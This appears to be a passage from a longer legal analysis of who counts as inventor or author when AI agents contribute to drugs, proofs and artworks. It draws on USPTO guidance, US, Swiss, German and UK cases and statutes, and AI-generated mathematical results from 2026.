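In February 2024 the US patent office took these rules for human partners and applied them to a person working with an AI system. Under the USPTO's guidance, someone who invented with AI had to make a significant contribution as measured by the Pannu factors, even if no other human took part. Among human partners, a contribution to one claim is enough. A person working alone with AI had to contribute significantly to every claim, since otherwise some claim would have no human inventor. The office added five principles:

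- Using an AI system does not stop a person who contributed significantly from being an inventor.
- Having a goal or presenting a problem is not conception, but the way a person constructs a prompt to draw out a particular solution may be a significant contribution.
- Building the invention, or merely recognising the value of the output, is not enough in itself. Changing the output significantly may be, and so in some situations may a successful experiment with it.
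- A person who develops an "essential building block" may be an inventor without taking part in every later step. This can include someone who trains an AI system for a specific problem.
- "Intellectual domination" over an AI system does not by itself make anyone the inventor of what it produces.

The office illustrated them with a transaxle, the part of a remote-controlled car that combines the gearbox and the axle. The example has five scenarios, according to the patent-law blog IPKat (2024). *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, a set of slides by three members of the office's AI working group (Kim, Kumar and Sked, 2024), covers three of the scenarios.

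The patent office was willing to let a person patent a design that came partly from an AI if the person's own contribution was substantial. In its example, two engineers, Ruth and Morgan, ask an AI system for an original transaxle design, read the result and agree that it should work. They are not inventors, because their prompt only restates the problem. Morgan then builds the transaxle exactly as the AI drew it, using steel for the casing, and the company adds a claim to a steel casing. Choosing steel contributes too little to make Morgan an inventor, because it is a common material in the industry. The engineers then ask for alternatives and get a casing that splits horizontally instead of vertically. They experiment with it, lengthen the casing and rearrange the parts, and Morgan designs a clip to hold the transmission in place. They are the inventors of this version, even though the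 AI suggested the horizontal split.

The principle about intellectual domination has the widest use outside patent law. The office said it covers someone "simply owning or overseeing" an AI system. A laboratory director may choose the projects, hire and fire the chemists and stop any experiment without ever having an idea about the molecule. By contrast, Link and Choi had no authority over the project, but each supplied part of the solution. Under this principle, the drug company can't argue that its head of research must be the inventor because she was in charge of the agent.

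### Why the office withdrew the guidance

On November 28, 2025, the USPTO rescinded all of its 2024 guidance. It explained that the Pannu factors determine which of several people are joint inventors, and an AI system is not a person. The factors therefore don't apply when only one person works with AI, and the ordinary test of conception applies instead.

This is hard to fault as a reading of the case law. The patent lawyer Osha (2025), in *USPTO Issues New Guidance On AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance*, had made a similar criticism of the earlier version, since the factors presuppose another human contributor. The third condition, for example, concerns what someone explained to "the real inventors", and there are none to explain anything to when a person works alone with an AI system.

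But Osha also found a confusion in the new reasoning: the rule that nobody can name an AI system as an inventor does not settle whether the system can do work that would qualify a human as an inventor. In 2024 the office had accepted that it could, while acknowledging that professional bodies disagreed. The Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, records that the American Intellectual Property Law Association had told the office that the core ideas remained with humans. An international federation of patent attorneys thought that AI could already produce patentable contributions to inventions for which a human had only set the direction, a description that fits the drug company's agent.

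Osha thought the new guidance did little for the complicated cases that the withdrawn guidance had tried, rightly or wrongly, to address. The Pannu factors no longer govern a person working alone with AI, but they can still be used to examine what the person added and how much of the solution it was. A scientific prize committee could ask the same about a proof or a discovery without having to decide who counts as a person under the Patent Act.

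### The substitution test

The 2024 guidance suggests a simple way to judge whether someone contributed enough to be an inventor, though the patent office did not lay it out as a procedure. The method is to imagine that a human researcher received the same instructions as the agent, took the same steps and delivered the same result, and then to ask who would be an inventor if everyone else's contributions were unchanged.

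If the user alone would be the inventor, the agent did the work of a technician, as it would have if the specifier had drawn five molecules and asked which worked best. If the researcher alone would be the inventor, the user conceived nothing. The goal-giver is in that position, as were Ruth and Morgan after their first prompt. If the user and the researcher would be joint inventors, the user supplied a real part of the solution, but not all of it.

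The test avoids two labels that prejudge the outcome: "tool," which suggests that the agent's user did everything, and "autonomous," which suggests that the user did nothing. Because it puts a human in the agent's place, courts can draw on more than a century of cases.

The test has two weaknesses. An agent may find a molecule by checking a million candidates, which no human researcher would attempt, so the imagined researcher has to be given superhuman patience. More importantly, the test doesn't settle what should happen when it finds joint inventorship and one of the inventors is a machine. Joint inventors can each conceive part of an idea, but together they must conceive all of it. When a human collaborates with an agent, no person has conceived the agent's part. In 2024 the patent office was prepared to overlook that gap if the human's share was significant. Its current standard, under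 which a person must have known every limitation, appears to require a person to have conceived the missing part as well.

### Fortress Iron and the inventor nobody could find

A case about railings has made gaps in a patent's list of inventors look more dangerous. Schmitz (2026) summarises the facts of *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc.* Fortress developed railing panels made of vertical cables with the help of Chinese companies. Its owner and an employee had the original idea, but two employees of one of those companies, Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, suggested changes that went into the final design. Fortress's patents named neither. During a lawsuit against a competitor, Digger, Fortress admitted that both were co-inventors. It managed to add Lin to the patents but could not find Huang, who had left his job.

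A court may correct the list of inventors only after giving "all parties concerned" notice and a hearing. On April 2, 2026, the Federal Circuit held that an omitted co-inventor is such a party. Fortress could not notify Huang, the omitted co-inventor, so the court could not add him. Under the statute, an error in naming inventors does not invalidate a patent if it can be corrected, and the judges inferred that a patent with an uncorrectable error is invalid. Both patents were therefore invalid, although they had named two of the true inventors from the start.

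*Pannu* had based the requirement to name every inventor on section 102(f) of the Patent Act, which Congress later repealed. The law firm Steptoe reports that the court, ruling after the repeal, concluded that the remaining sections, read together, still require a valid patent to list all the inventors.

Crowell's *Who Invented That?* (2026) imagines a lawsuit over a patent that names a human inventor, in which the evidence shows that an AI system conceived the whole claimed invention. Fortress might have found and added Huang one day, but nobody can ever add an AI as an inventor, so there appears to be no way to save the patent. The law firm also warns more broadly that a court might hold a claim unpatentable because of an AI contribution, and it advises companies that invent with AI to obtain claims that each reflect human invention.

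A good reply to the broader warning is that only a human can be an inventor under *Thaler v. Vidal*, so leaving an AI system off the list of inventors is not an error that needs correcting. The office made this argument in the Federal Register in 2024. It said that the statute requires applicants to name the people who invented something, whatever an AI system contributed, and that being unable to list the AI does not make the invention unpatentable. The office has since rescinded that document, but the argument rests on the statute and does not depend on the Pannu factors.

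The reply does not make the patent in Crowell's example valid. If the AI conceived everything, no human, including the person named on the patent, invented it, and the patent would have failed for that reason even without *Fortress Iron*. The case adds a reason to find every human who contributed, including contractors and people who have since left.

### Developers of specialised models

The developers of an AI model may be easy to overlook as joint inventors. IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors*, published in July 2025, describes a technology company that trains a model to design new battery materials. A university scientist who did not help build the model uses it to find a breakthrough compound. If training the model was a significant contribution to the compound, the developers would be joint inventors, and like Choi they would own a share of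 the whole patent. The article argues that the makers of general-purpose models pose little risk, comparing them to people who write a reference work. Its main concern is models built for a narrow problem, such as designing a molecule to block one particular enzyme.

The article relied on the 2024 building-blocks principle, which the office has withdrawn. But the Pannu factors still apply between a developer and a user because both are human, and *Dana-Farber* is still good law.

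Developers still face two obstacles. First, they usually do not know what their model will find. Freeman and Wood knew what PD-L1 was and what it did, whereas a team that trains a model to block an enzyme may never have thought of the molecule it later suggests. Such a team has built a better way of searching, which resembles a research plan more than part of a solution. Second, joint inventors need some connection to each other, and a scientist who licenses a model and never speaks to its makers has no open line of communication with them. The developers could reply that using their model is like reading a colleague's report and building on it, which *Kimberly-Clark* allows. That reply is weak if the model reflects only general chemistry, but much stronger if the developers discovered a chemical core themselves, built the model to use it and then worked with the customer on the search.

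If the developer built the drug company's agent to look for medicines in general, nothing suggests that anyone at the developer supplied part of this molecule.

### The specifier's share

If a human researcher took the agent's place, the specifier would have a real chance of qualifying as a joint inventor. She could easily show a connection between them, because the researcher would have received her brief and worked from it. It would be harder to show that her contribution was significant.

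Much depends on where the chemical core came from. If she designed it and the finished molecule works largely because of it, she supplied a central part of the structure, as Link may have done with the one-piece lens. If dozens of existing drugs use the same core, choosing it is more like Morgan's choice of steel, and telling a researcher about it is more like explaining the state of the art.

A claim to a molecule does not mention the protein target or the side effects. *Dana-Farber* shows that this omission does not necessarily rule out joint inventorship. If she discovered that blocking this protein treats the disease, the researcher would have had no reason to make the molecule without her, and she could argue that her discovery was a building block like Freeman's. If she took the target from a published review, she only passed on what others in the field already knew.

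Suppose that both the core and the discovery about the protein were hers. If a human researcher had done the agent's part, she and that researcher would almost certainly be joint inventors, and the company would have a sound patent naming both. Her own work is the same when the agent does that part. Under the 2024 guidance she could probably have been the sole named inventor, but under the office's present standard she probably cannot be, because she never had the complete molecule in mind and no other person supplied the rest.

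## Prompting, choosing and recognising: contributions around the agent's work

The specifier contributed before the agent started, and the selector contributed after it had finished. Most people who use agents also contribute before or after the agent's work. They write prompts, choose among the outputs, and sometimes recognise that an output is valuable. Any of these acts can draw on years of expertise or take almost no thought.

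### What a prompt adds

An agent's result may depend on a prompt that contains no part of that result. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anthropic reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, instances of the model that each did part of the work. They found a new lower bound along the way. Sumner's messages during the run were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself", and Anthropic thinks they helped.

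If Anthropic is right, the result might not exist without Sumner, who kept the work going. But Claude chose the mathematics, and a supervisor who says "keep going" to a discouraged doctoral student does not become an author of the student's theorem.

A prompt can take skill to write and still contain none of the solution. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had released the prompt behind one of its model's proofs, and that it revealed quirky tricks engineers use to get better work from the model. Such tricks show knowledge of the model rather than of the problem. One test is whether the same words would work just as well for an unrelated problem. "Keep going" would, but the specifier's brief, with its protein target and chemical core, would be useless for any other project.

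The same check works for long exchanges. One chemist might read an agent's first attempt and reply that the molecule would break apart in stomach acid, and that replacing a particular oxygen atom with nitrogen would prevent this. Another might ask for a new version forty times without giving a reason. Only the first chemist has contributed any chemical knowledge, though the second transcript could be longer.

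### An accident nobody noticed

Long before AI, courts had to decide whether someone who makes something new without realising it has invented it. *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), a case in the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, concerned the antibiotic ampicillin. The known form contained water and kept badly. On December 26, 1962, Norman Grant and a colleague applied to patent a dry crystalline form that lasted much longer. Herbert Silvestri and David Johnson of Bristol Myers had made the same form months earlier, but their company applied for a patent only after seeing Grant's. The patent office's board decided that nobody at Bristol had recognised the new form in time.

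The court accepted the board's rule that nobody has conceived a new form of an old substance until they recognise that it exists, but it disagreed about the facts. On April 7, 1962, a Bristol employee had compared infrared readings and written in the log that one batch was a different crystal form. A notebook entry in July called it "Form two", and in November the company asked the US drug regulator for rules that would let it sell the new form. It was enough that Silvestri and Johnson knew they had something different, and Silvestri did not need to have described it in the words of Grant's claim.

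The Federal Circuit's *Invitrogen Corporation v. Clontech Laboratories, Inc.* (2005) applied the rule to a case that looks more like an agent's run. The enzyme reverse transcriptase copies RNA into DNA, but its natural form also destroys the RNA. A version that left the RNA intact would let scientists reuse it. In 1984, Stephen Goff and Naoko Tanese at Columbia University prepared about 100 random mutants of the enzyme's gene. Two of them, H7 and H8, produced this version, but the tests available at the time could not detect this because the bacteria used to make the enzymes also made a similar RNA-destroying enzyme. Goff worked out the genetic sequences of H7 and H8 in 1986. A new test finally showed in March 1987 that their enzymes left RNA intact, but by then Invitrogen had made its own version.

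Invitrogen later sued Clontech for infringement, and Clontech replied that Goff had invented the enzyme first. The trial court agreed and dated his conception to 1984, or 1986 at the latest, which led to a judgment that 221 of Invitrogen's claims were invalid. The Federal Circuit set the judgment aside because an inventor must "appreciate that which he has invented", and Goff had said of the mutants in his testimony that "it wasn't that we wanted one". But he also said he had begun to suspect the truth by late 1986, so the judges sent the case back for the trial court to determine whether other evidence supported him.

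Goff had the enzyme in his laboratory and its genetic sequence in his records, but neither was enough. An inventor can also understand an invention while getting some of its details wrong. The law firm Fish & Richardson describes a dispute between Sanofi and Pfizer over a stretch of DNA. Pfizer had misread 8 of the sequence's 1,143 letters but still won, because it was the first to isolate the DNA and appreciate why it mattered.

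These rulings are consistent with *Burroughs Wellcome*, which held that inventors need not know that their invention will work. The company's scientists had the idea of using AZT against HIV before they could prove it worked, whereas Goff had the enzyme without the idea. An agent can leave its user in Goff's position. If it saves forty molecules to a folder that nobody opens, no human has invented any of them. The agent's log would not be enough evidence of invention either if nobody had read it. In an earlier case that the Federal Circuit discussed in *Invitrogen*, a researcher named Langer had taken x-ray photographs that revealed his new catalyst, but he lost because nothing showed that anyone had interpreted them in time.

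### Why noticing is not enough

In *Silvestri*, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals wrote that an unappreciated accident does not defeat the patent right of whoever "was the first to recognize" the invention. This rule protects someone who both made and understood the invention, as Grant and Invitrogen each had, from an earlier maker who did not know what he had. It does not give a patent to someone who only recognises the value of what another person made, although the quoted words, read alone, seem to make the first person to see the value of an agent's molecule its inventor.

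The Federal Circuit refused plant patents to Walter Beineke in *In Re Beineke* (2012) because he had only found the trees he wanted to patent, two white oaks about a hundred years old that appeared to have unusually good qualities. US law offers plant patents to anyone who "invents or discovers" a new variety and reproduces it without seeds, for example by grafting. The court held that he must also have contributed to creating the trees. The ruling concerns a special statute, and JD Supra reported that the patent office itself admitted a conflict with earlier plant-patent decisions. The case therefore illustrates the difference between recognising and inventing but does not settle the matter for drugs.

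With an agent, the human may not be the first to recognise that a result matters. Goff's mutants came without labels, but an agent normally explains why each of its candidates should work. In the run that Sumner started, the subagents searched for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. A person who then learned from the write-up that the result was new and important contributed much less than someone who discovers a result's importance in unexplained data.

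### The Swiss court's answer

A Swiss court has given recognition much more weight. In his application there, for a food container, Thaler asked for DABUS to be named as inventor, or failing that nobody, or failing that himself. In June 2025 the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025) rejected the first two requests but allowed Thaler to be named as inventor.

The judges reviewed legal scholarship on which of the people around an AI system counts as the inventor. Some scholars choose the person who assembles the data, and others choose the user who gives the system a problem. Most favour the person who sees the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. The judges found this view understandable because the result is what matters in patent law, however the inventor arrived at it, and chance discoveries can be patented. They also agreed with the objection that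 paying for an AI system does not make someone an inventor.

The court left largely open which contribution is required and relied on several together, without adopting the majority view outright. Thaler had helped supply the data and train DABUS, and he had taken the finished invention to his patent attorneys. Germany's Bundesgerichtshof (2024) had already accepted an application naming a human who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

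The evidence that Thaler recognised anything was thin. He had explained that DABUS turned its output into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys", and the Bundesverwaltungsgericht inferred from this that he had seen for himself that the output was a patentable invention. But he could have written the same sentence if he had forwarded every output to his attorneys unread. The American courts in *Silvestri* and *Invitrogen* wanted records from the time showing that someone had understood what was new.

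Thaler also maintained that no one had given DABUS a problem to work on. The Swiss patent office thought this technically impossible. The court did not decide who was right, and named him as the inventor despite his own account that no human had made an inventive contribution. In the United States, judges had accepted the same kind of account without questioning it and left the inventions without an inventor.

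The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), makes the ruling sound stricter. It says an inventor must contribute "substantially" to the AI process, recognise the outcome as a patentable invention and apply for protection. But applying for a patent shows an interest in owning the invention and adds nothing to the solution. Haug Partners' *Swiss Court Signals More Lenient Approach to AI Inventions* (2025) considered the Swiss standard relatively low compared with the American one. That assessment seems right, given how little evidence of recognition satisfied the court.

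### Copyright and control

Copyright law deals with control more directly. It protects expression, such as the particular words of a novel or the shapes and colours of a picture, and the author is whoever determined that expression. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, that prompts alone do not give users of current AI systems enough control to make them authors. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the system determines how they are expressed. Repeatedly revising the prompt does not change this, in the office's view, because the user still has to wait and see what the system produces.

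The office was just as doubtful about choosing among outputs. Some people had compared users of image generators to Jackson Pollock, who could not predict exactly where his paint would land. The office replied that Pollock controlled the colours, layers and movements of his arm. It thought picking one image from many uncontrolled ones was more like tending a garden.

People can still own the parts they made. Mills (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, describes the US Copyright Office's 2023 decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel by Kris Kashtanova with AI-generated pictures. Kashtanova received copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of the novel's elements, but not in the individual images. The selection counted because the finished arrangement expressed Kashtanova's own choices, whereas choosing one picture and discarding the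 rest leaves no arrangement to protect.

Thaler lost in copyright as he had in patents. He had named his "Creativity Machine" as the author of a picture, and the courts held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an author must be human. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which is not a ruling on its merits, though Mills writes that the rule is now settled for the foreseeable future. The appeals court had declined to consider Thaler's argument that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine.

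*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question more directly. Jason Allen made a picture with the image generator Midjourney, won a prize for it at the Colorado State Fair and sued after the Copyright Office refused to register it. He said he had entered at least 624 prompts, which is good evidence of effort but weak evidence of control. If he asked for a taller figure on the left and got one, while the rest stayed as it was, he determined part of the picture. If each prompt produced a new picture and he stopped when he liked one, he mostly chose among pictures Midjourney had generated.

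Chinese courts have both granted and refused copyright protection for AI-generated images. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture of a young woman that a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own judgement. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer could not show from records of the process what creative choices he had made. The two rulings can be reconciled because both courts looked for a person's choices in the final image.

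Control is a better test for pictures than for inventions. A photographer who decides the pose and lighting controls the picture, but chemists do not control whether a molecule binds to a protein, and patent law has never required them to. Copyright adds the idea of dividing a work into layers and crediting people for the layers they made. Mathematicians have started doing something similar with proofs.

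### Three results from autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems and that the manuscripts address 372 of them. They solve 63% of those problems in full and special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that most problems received a single prompt.

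When a prompt only states a problem from the mathematical literature, the prompter is a goal-giver, and even the goal came from someone else. Assembling the list of problems and building the model were real achievements by people at OpenAI, but neither supplied the argument of a particular proof. Hints are harder to rule out because, as Leech and colleagues note, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders cannot check whether the other prompts contained a useful suggestion.

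OpenAI had already declined to claim human authorship of an earlier batch of proofs. The company wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that doing so for a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent how it came about. Its employees said they had helped prepare the manuscripts, translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and taken responsibility for their correctness.

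That same October, Anthropic described a discovery with even less human involvement. The problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Researchers had widely assumed that any method would need exponential time, meaning the work multiplies with every few choices added. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves this, and the company says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Someone must still have trained the model and started it, just as Sumner started the other run. But if the company's account is accurate, none of those people conceived any part of the algorithm, and being the first at Anthropic to read it would not change that.

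The third result had human authors, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song. In November, they posted a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their explanation that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. By the substitution test, they would be joint inventors only if their simplifications changed the algorithm significantly.

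Khanna and his colleagues did much of the technical work on a creative idea from an AI, which reverses a division of labour that seemed natural only months earlier. In June 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described a future in which humans would claim the creative parts of large projects and AI would do most of the technical work, according to an article quoted by Willison (2026).

Two other teams came close to showing how replaceable a prompter can be. Scientific American reported that they had used the same underlying model on the same problem and submitted overlapping papers within three hours and 18 minutes of each other. Ragavan had talked with the model over several rounds and tidied up its draft, while Ananth and Sahai had used a system built at UCLA to help models criticise their own solutions. Ananth and Sahai wrote that the model had produced the construction and main proof ideas.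 When different people using different methods get much the same answer from one model, the answer probably owes more to the model than to either team's prompting. The coincidence proves little by itself, though, because humans also make the same discovery independently.

### Credit for checking and explaining

The people who checked these results may deserve credit even if the ideas were not theirs. An unchecked proof has limited value because a false one can convince even its publishers. In February 2026, OpenAI released its model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI at first thought the attempt at the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after mathematicians studied it. OpenAI also withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within four days of the October release, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier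 of mathematics.

Someone who finds out which proofs are sound adds knowledge that nobody had before. Broder's team also added new knowledge about AZT, using expertise that few others had. The team got no share in the main patents, because under patent law a contributor is either a co-owner or gets nothing. Mathematicians can instead credit one person for an idea and another for showing that it is true.

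Explaining a proof has a separate value, because people study proofs partly to understand why a theorem is true and to use the method elsewhere. A proof that only a computer can follow does not help much with either. When an OpenAI model solved a problem in May 2026 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one of the nine, Will Sawin, later produced a new result by working out a specific value for a number that the original proof had left unspecified. The companion paper let all nine take credit for their own work without claiming the model's.

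Someone who explains an AI's proof can also restore credit to earlier mathematicians. Miller (2026) criticised OpenAI's ten advances for poor citations in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*. Tracing which parts of a proof came from whom is slow, but without it readers may credit a machine with an idea that a person published decades ago.

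Machines are starting to take over the work of checking too. Lean can check a proof more reliably than any referee, and Claude's subagents reviewed one another's arguments before a human saw them. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the problem mathematicians had asked about, but an agent may soon do that well. Checking should earn less credit as it gets easier, but a person who did difficult checking that no machine had done should not lose credit for it.

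A more serious worry is that people will sign for work they have not examined. Ananth and Sahai refined and verified their paper and said that they took responsibility for its claims, but anyone could make the same promise without reading the paper. A checker earns credit by working with enough skill and care that they would probably have found a mistake if there were one. Readers usually assume that a paper's authors had its ideas, so those who only checked and simplified should say so, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did.

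### The selector

If the agent ranked its forty molecules and the selector took the first, he did little more than accept its recommendation. A research director who picks the best of her chemists' forty proposals does not become its inventor either.

He would have a better claim to credit if the agent had ranked the molecule thirty-first. Suppose he knew from work on related compounds that it would stay in the blood for days instead of hours, and he wrote down why before the laboratory tested it. He would have recognised an advantage that the agent had missed. His written reasons would matter more than his success, because a random pick from forty molecules has a one-in-forty chance of success if only one works, and usually succeeds if most do.

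In the United States, the selector's most encouraging precedent is the case of Janet Rideout, who picked AZT from Burroughs Wellcome's compounds and was named as one of the inventors. But AZT was already known, and the invention was the idea of using it against HIV, which came from Rideout and her colleagues. In the selector's case, the agent had proposed all forty molecules for the company's chosen disease before he saw them. The company also wants to patent the molecule itself, whose structure he learned from the agent's list.

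His position would be closer to Rideout's if he realised that the molecule could treat a disease that neither the brief nor the agent had mentioned, and the company claimed that use. The idea of the use would be his, but a court would still have to decide whether he could regard a molecule that an agent had just produced as a known starting material, as Rideout had regarded AZT.

A Swiss court might be more receptive to the selector's claim on the molecule, since most scholars the Bundesverwaltungsgericht cited would accept a person who recognised the output as a patentable invention as the inventor. But Thaler had also supplied data and trained DABUS. The selector did neither, so the court would have to go further for him than it did for Thaler.

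## Naming a human inventor or author without testing the contribution

The Swiss judges at least considered what Thaler had done before they accepted him as the inventor. Other rules put a human name on a result without any such inquiry, and some lawyers now want patents that name no inventor at all. The rules fall into four groups:

- Under a checked contribution test, the named person must have contributed to the result, and an official or a judge examines whether they did.
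- Under an unchecked contribution test, the requirement is similar, but officials take the applicant's word for it at filing.
- Under an open default, the law assigns the result to whoever holds a certain position, whatever that person added to its content.
- With no named creator, the result has an owner, and nobody has to say who made it.

The US Copyright Office checks the human contribution to works made with AI. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, explains that applicants to the office must disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and describe what the human author contributed. The office has registered hundreds of works that contain such material but refused to register Jason Allen's picture.

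The US patent office presumes that the people named are the true inventors, so it mostly doesn't check who conceived the invention. Any check usually comes later, when somebody has a financial reason to pay for it. Barr challenged the named inventors because it wanted to sell AZT, and Digger did so to defend itself against Fortress. Most patents never end up in court, so nobody tests who conceived those inventions.

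British law by default treats the producer of a sound recording as its author. The purpose is to reward investment, so the producer need not be creative. A recording of birdsong gets much the same protection as a recording of music.

Germany once gave the right to a patent to the applicant instead of the inventor, and its courts accepted that an invention could belong to a business from the start. A 1936 statute ended both practices, according to the Federal Court of Justice's *Decision X ZB 5/22* (2024). Since then, the right to a patent has belonged first to a human inventor, and German law also protects the inventor's personal interest in recognition.

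### The German DABUS decision

The 2024 decision ended Thaler's dispute in Germany over the same kind of container. He had offered the court four options for naming the inventor. It could accept DABUS, or declare that no name was necessary. It could accept Thaler, with a sentence in the patent's description attributing the invention to DABUS. Or it could accept Thaler with a note on the form that he had "prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention".

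The court allowed only the last version. Although DABUS had done the same work in both versions, the court thought the sentence in the description cast doubt on whether Thaler was the inventor, whereas the note presented DABUS as a tool he had used.

To explain why a human could be the inventor, the court started from its older cases on human co-inventors. Under those cases, a co-inventor's contribution need not be inventive by itself, and judges should not split the claim into features and ask which ones were already known. The cases exclude only contributions that did not influence the overall success or that someone made on another person's instructions. The court concluded that when an AI system helped find the solution, a human contribution that "significantly influenced the overall success" is enough to make that person the inventor.

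The German court's test is easier to meet than the American one, since it does not require anyone to have had the whole solution in mind before the machine produced it.

The court then declined to decide what kind of contribution qualifies. It listed possibilities that scholars had discussed, including building or owning the system, training it in a special way, starting the search, and checking and selecting the results. In the drug company's case, the outside developer, the goal-giver and the selector could each point to something on that list that they did.

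The judges saw no need to choose because they thought somebody would always qualify. According to them, no system searches for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence". An applicant can therefore always truthfully name at least one person, even if the applicant believes the AI made the main contribution.

Finally, the court said that the patent office is not, in principle, responsible for checking whether the named person is the inventor. Applicants must assess this themselves and tell the truth. A mistake has no direct effect on the application, but someone who claims to be the real inventor can demand the rights and have the name corrected. The court accepted Thaler's designation on these terms, without deciding whether he was the inventor.

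### Is the German test substantive?

When two people claim the same invention, the German standard is a real test of contribution. A court can ask which of them influenced the solution, and the person it rules against loses the patent.

The requirement to name a human inventor is close to nominal when the other candidate is a machine. The remedies that the Federal Court of Justice described are for people who say they are the true inventor, and DABUS will never bring a claim. The court also left no room for a finding that an invention has no inventor. American judges could reach that result in *Thaler v. Vidal* because they accepted that Thaler had conceived nothing. A German applicant who named someone with no real part in the work would be making a false statement, but it is hard to see who would expose it if no other human had done the work.

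In the court's defence, the case was about how to fill in a form. That was separate from whether the container was new and inventive enough for a patent, and from whether Thaler would win a dispute over ownership. Judges often leave a threshold open until a case depends on it. The court also had no reason to delay every application while officials investigated who had thought of what.

The court's factual premise is less convincing now, though. The writings it cited date from 2019 to 2023, before agents could work alone for days. The premise is still literally true in late 2026, since people still train and start the models. But the court needed the stronger premise that some human contribution always has a significant influence on the success.

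That conclusion depends on what "influence" means. If it means that the result would not exist without the person, someone always qualifies, but so does whoever installed the computers. If it means helping to shape the solution, several results from autumn 2026 appear to have no qualifying human. Anthropic reported no human input into the core of its 3-SAT algorithm, and most of the problems behind OpenAI's October proofs received a single prompt. The court excluded contributions that are insignificant "in relation to the solution", which suggests that it had the second meaning in mind. On that reading, the court's assurance that there is always someone to name no longer holds.

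Companies that buy their agents face a further difficulty. Thaler built, owned and ran DABUS, so the court did not have to choose between the builder and the user. If preparing the system makes someone an inventor, the inventors of the drug company's molecule may be engineers at the developer who have never heard of the disease. The drug company could name them truthfully, but it would then need to acquire their rights.

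### Section 9(3) in the United Kingdom

The UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 9* (1988) normally treats the person who creates a work as its author. When a computer generates a text, play, piece of music or picture without a human author, Section 9(3) treats the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Copyright in these works lasts 50 years. The UK government thinks that for a general-purpose AI this person will usually be whoever typed the prompt.

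So if the drug company's agent had written a poem, the person who gave it a one-sentence goal would probably count as the poem's author. This is a legal fiction, but an open one, because she would not have to claim that she chose any of the words.

Lord Young, the minister who introduced the rule, wanted people to be able to invest in AI "with confidence". The UK government also meant the rule to cover weather maps and statistical data, which were valuable and expensive to generate in the 1980s but had no clear protection. The government now doubts that anyone needs this incentive to generate text and pictures, since an AI system can produce them in bulk at very little cost.

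The rule may also contradict itself. It covers only original works, and courts have since defined originality as an author's own intellectual creation, reflecting that person's choices and "personal touch". It is hard to see how a work without a human author could meet that definition. The government expects that a court would still give section 9(3) some effect, since Parliament clearly intended it to have one, but no case law shows how. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules that are also largely untested.

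In the government's consultation, 78% of online respondents on this topic opposed keeping the protection. Many came from the creative industries and feared competition from machine-made work. AI companies did not defend it much either, and OpenAI told the government it does not claim copyright in its models' outputs. The government found little evidence that anybody uses the protection. In March 2026 it proposed removing the protection unless evidence of its value emerges, while keeping copyright for works that people create with AI assistance.

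Section 9(3) remains in force for now, and repeal does not look imminent. The law firm Stephenson Harwood noted in *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright and artificial intelligence* that the government had set no timetable. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a House of Commons letter dated October 13, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage was still asking which minister was responsible for the subject.

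### Making the organiser the inventor

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, propose a standard they call functional equivalence. When reasonable record-keeping cannot separate human from machine contributions, they would treat the two as equivalent and give the rights to a human. Their reason is that the law needs a rule it can apply, and they do not claim that people and machines have equal moral standing.

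One proposal for patents would name as inventor the human or humans who organised the AI's search, verified the result and reduced it to practice, even if the AI had supplied the decisive insight. The inventor would have to explain how the invention works and how others can reproduce it, and tell the patent office about the AI's role. Congress would have to change the statute to allow this.

This is more demanding than section 9(3) because the inventor has to do real work. It still tests the inventor's contribution, but looks for organising, checking and building instead of conception. The duty to disclose the AI's role is its best feature, because a company could admit that the agent found the molecule without giving competitors a reason to attack the patent.

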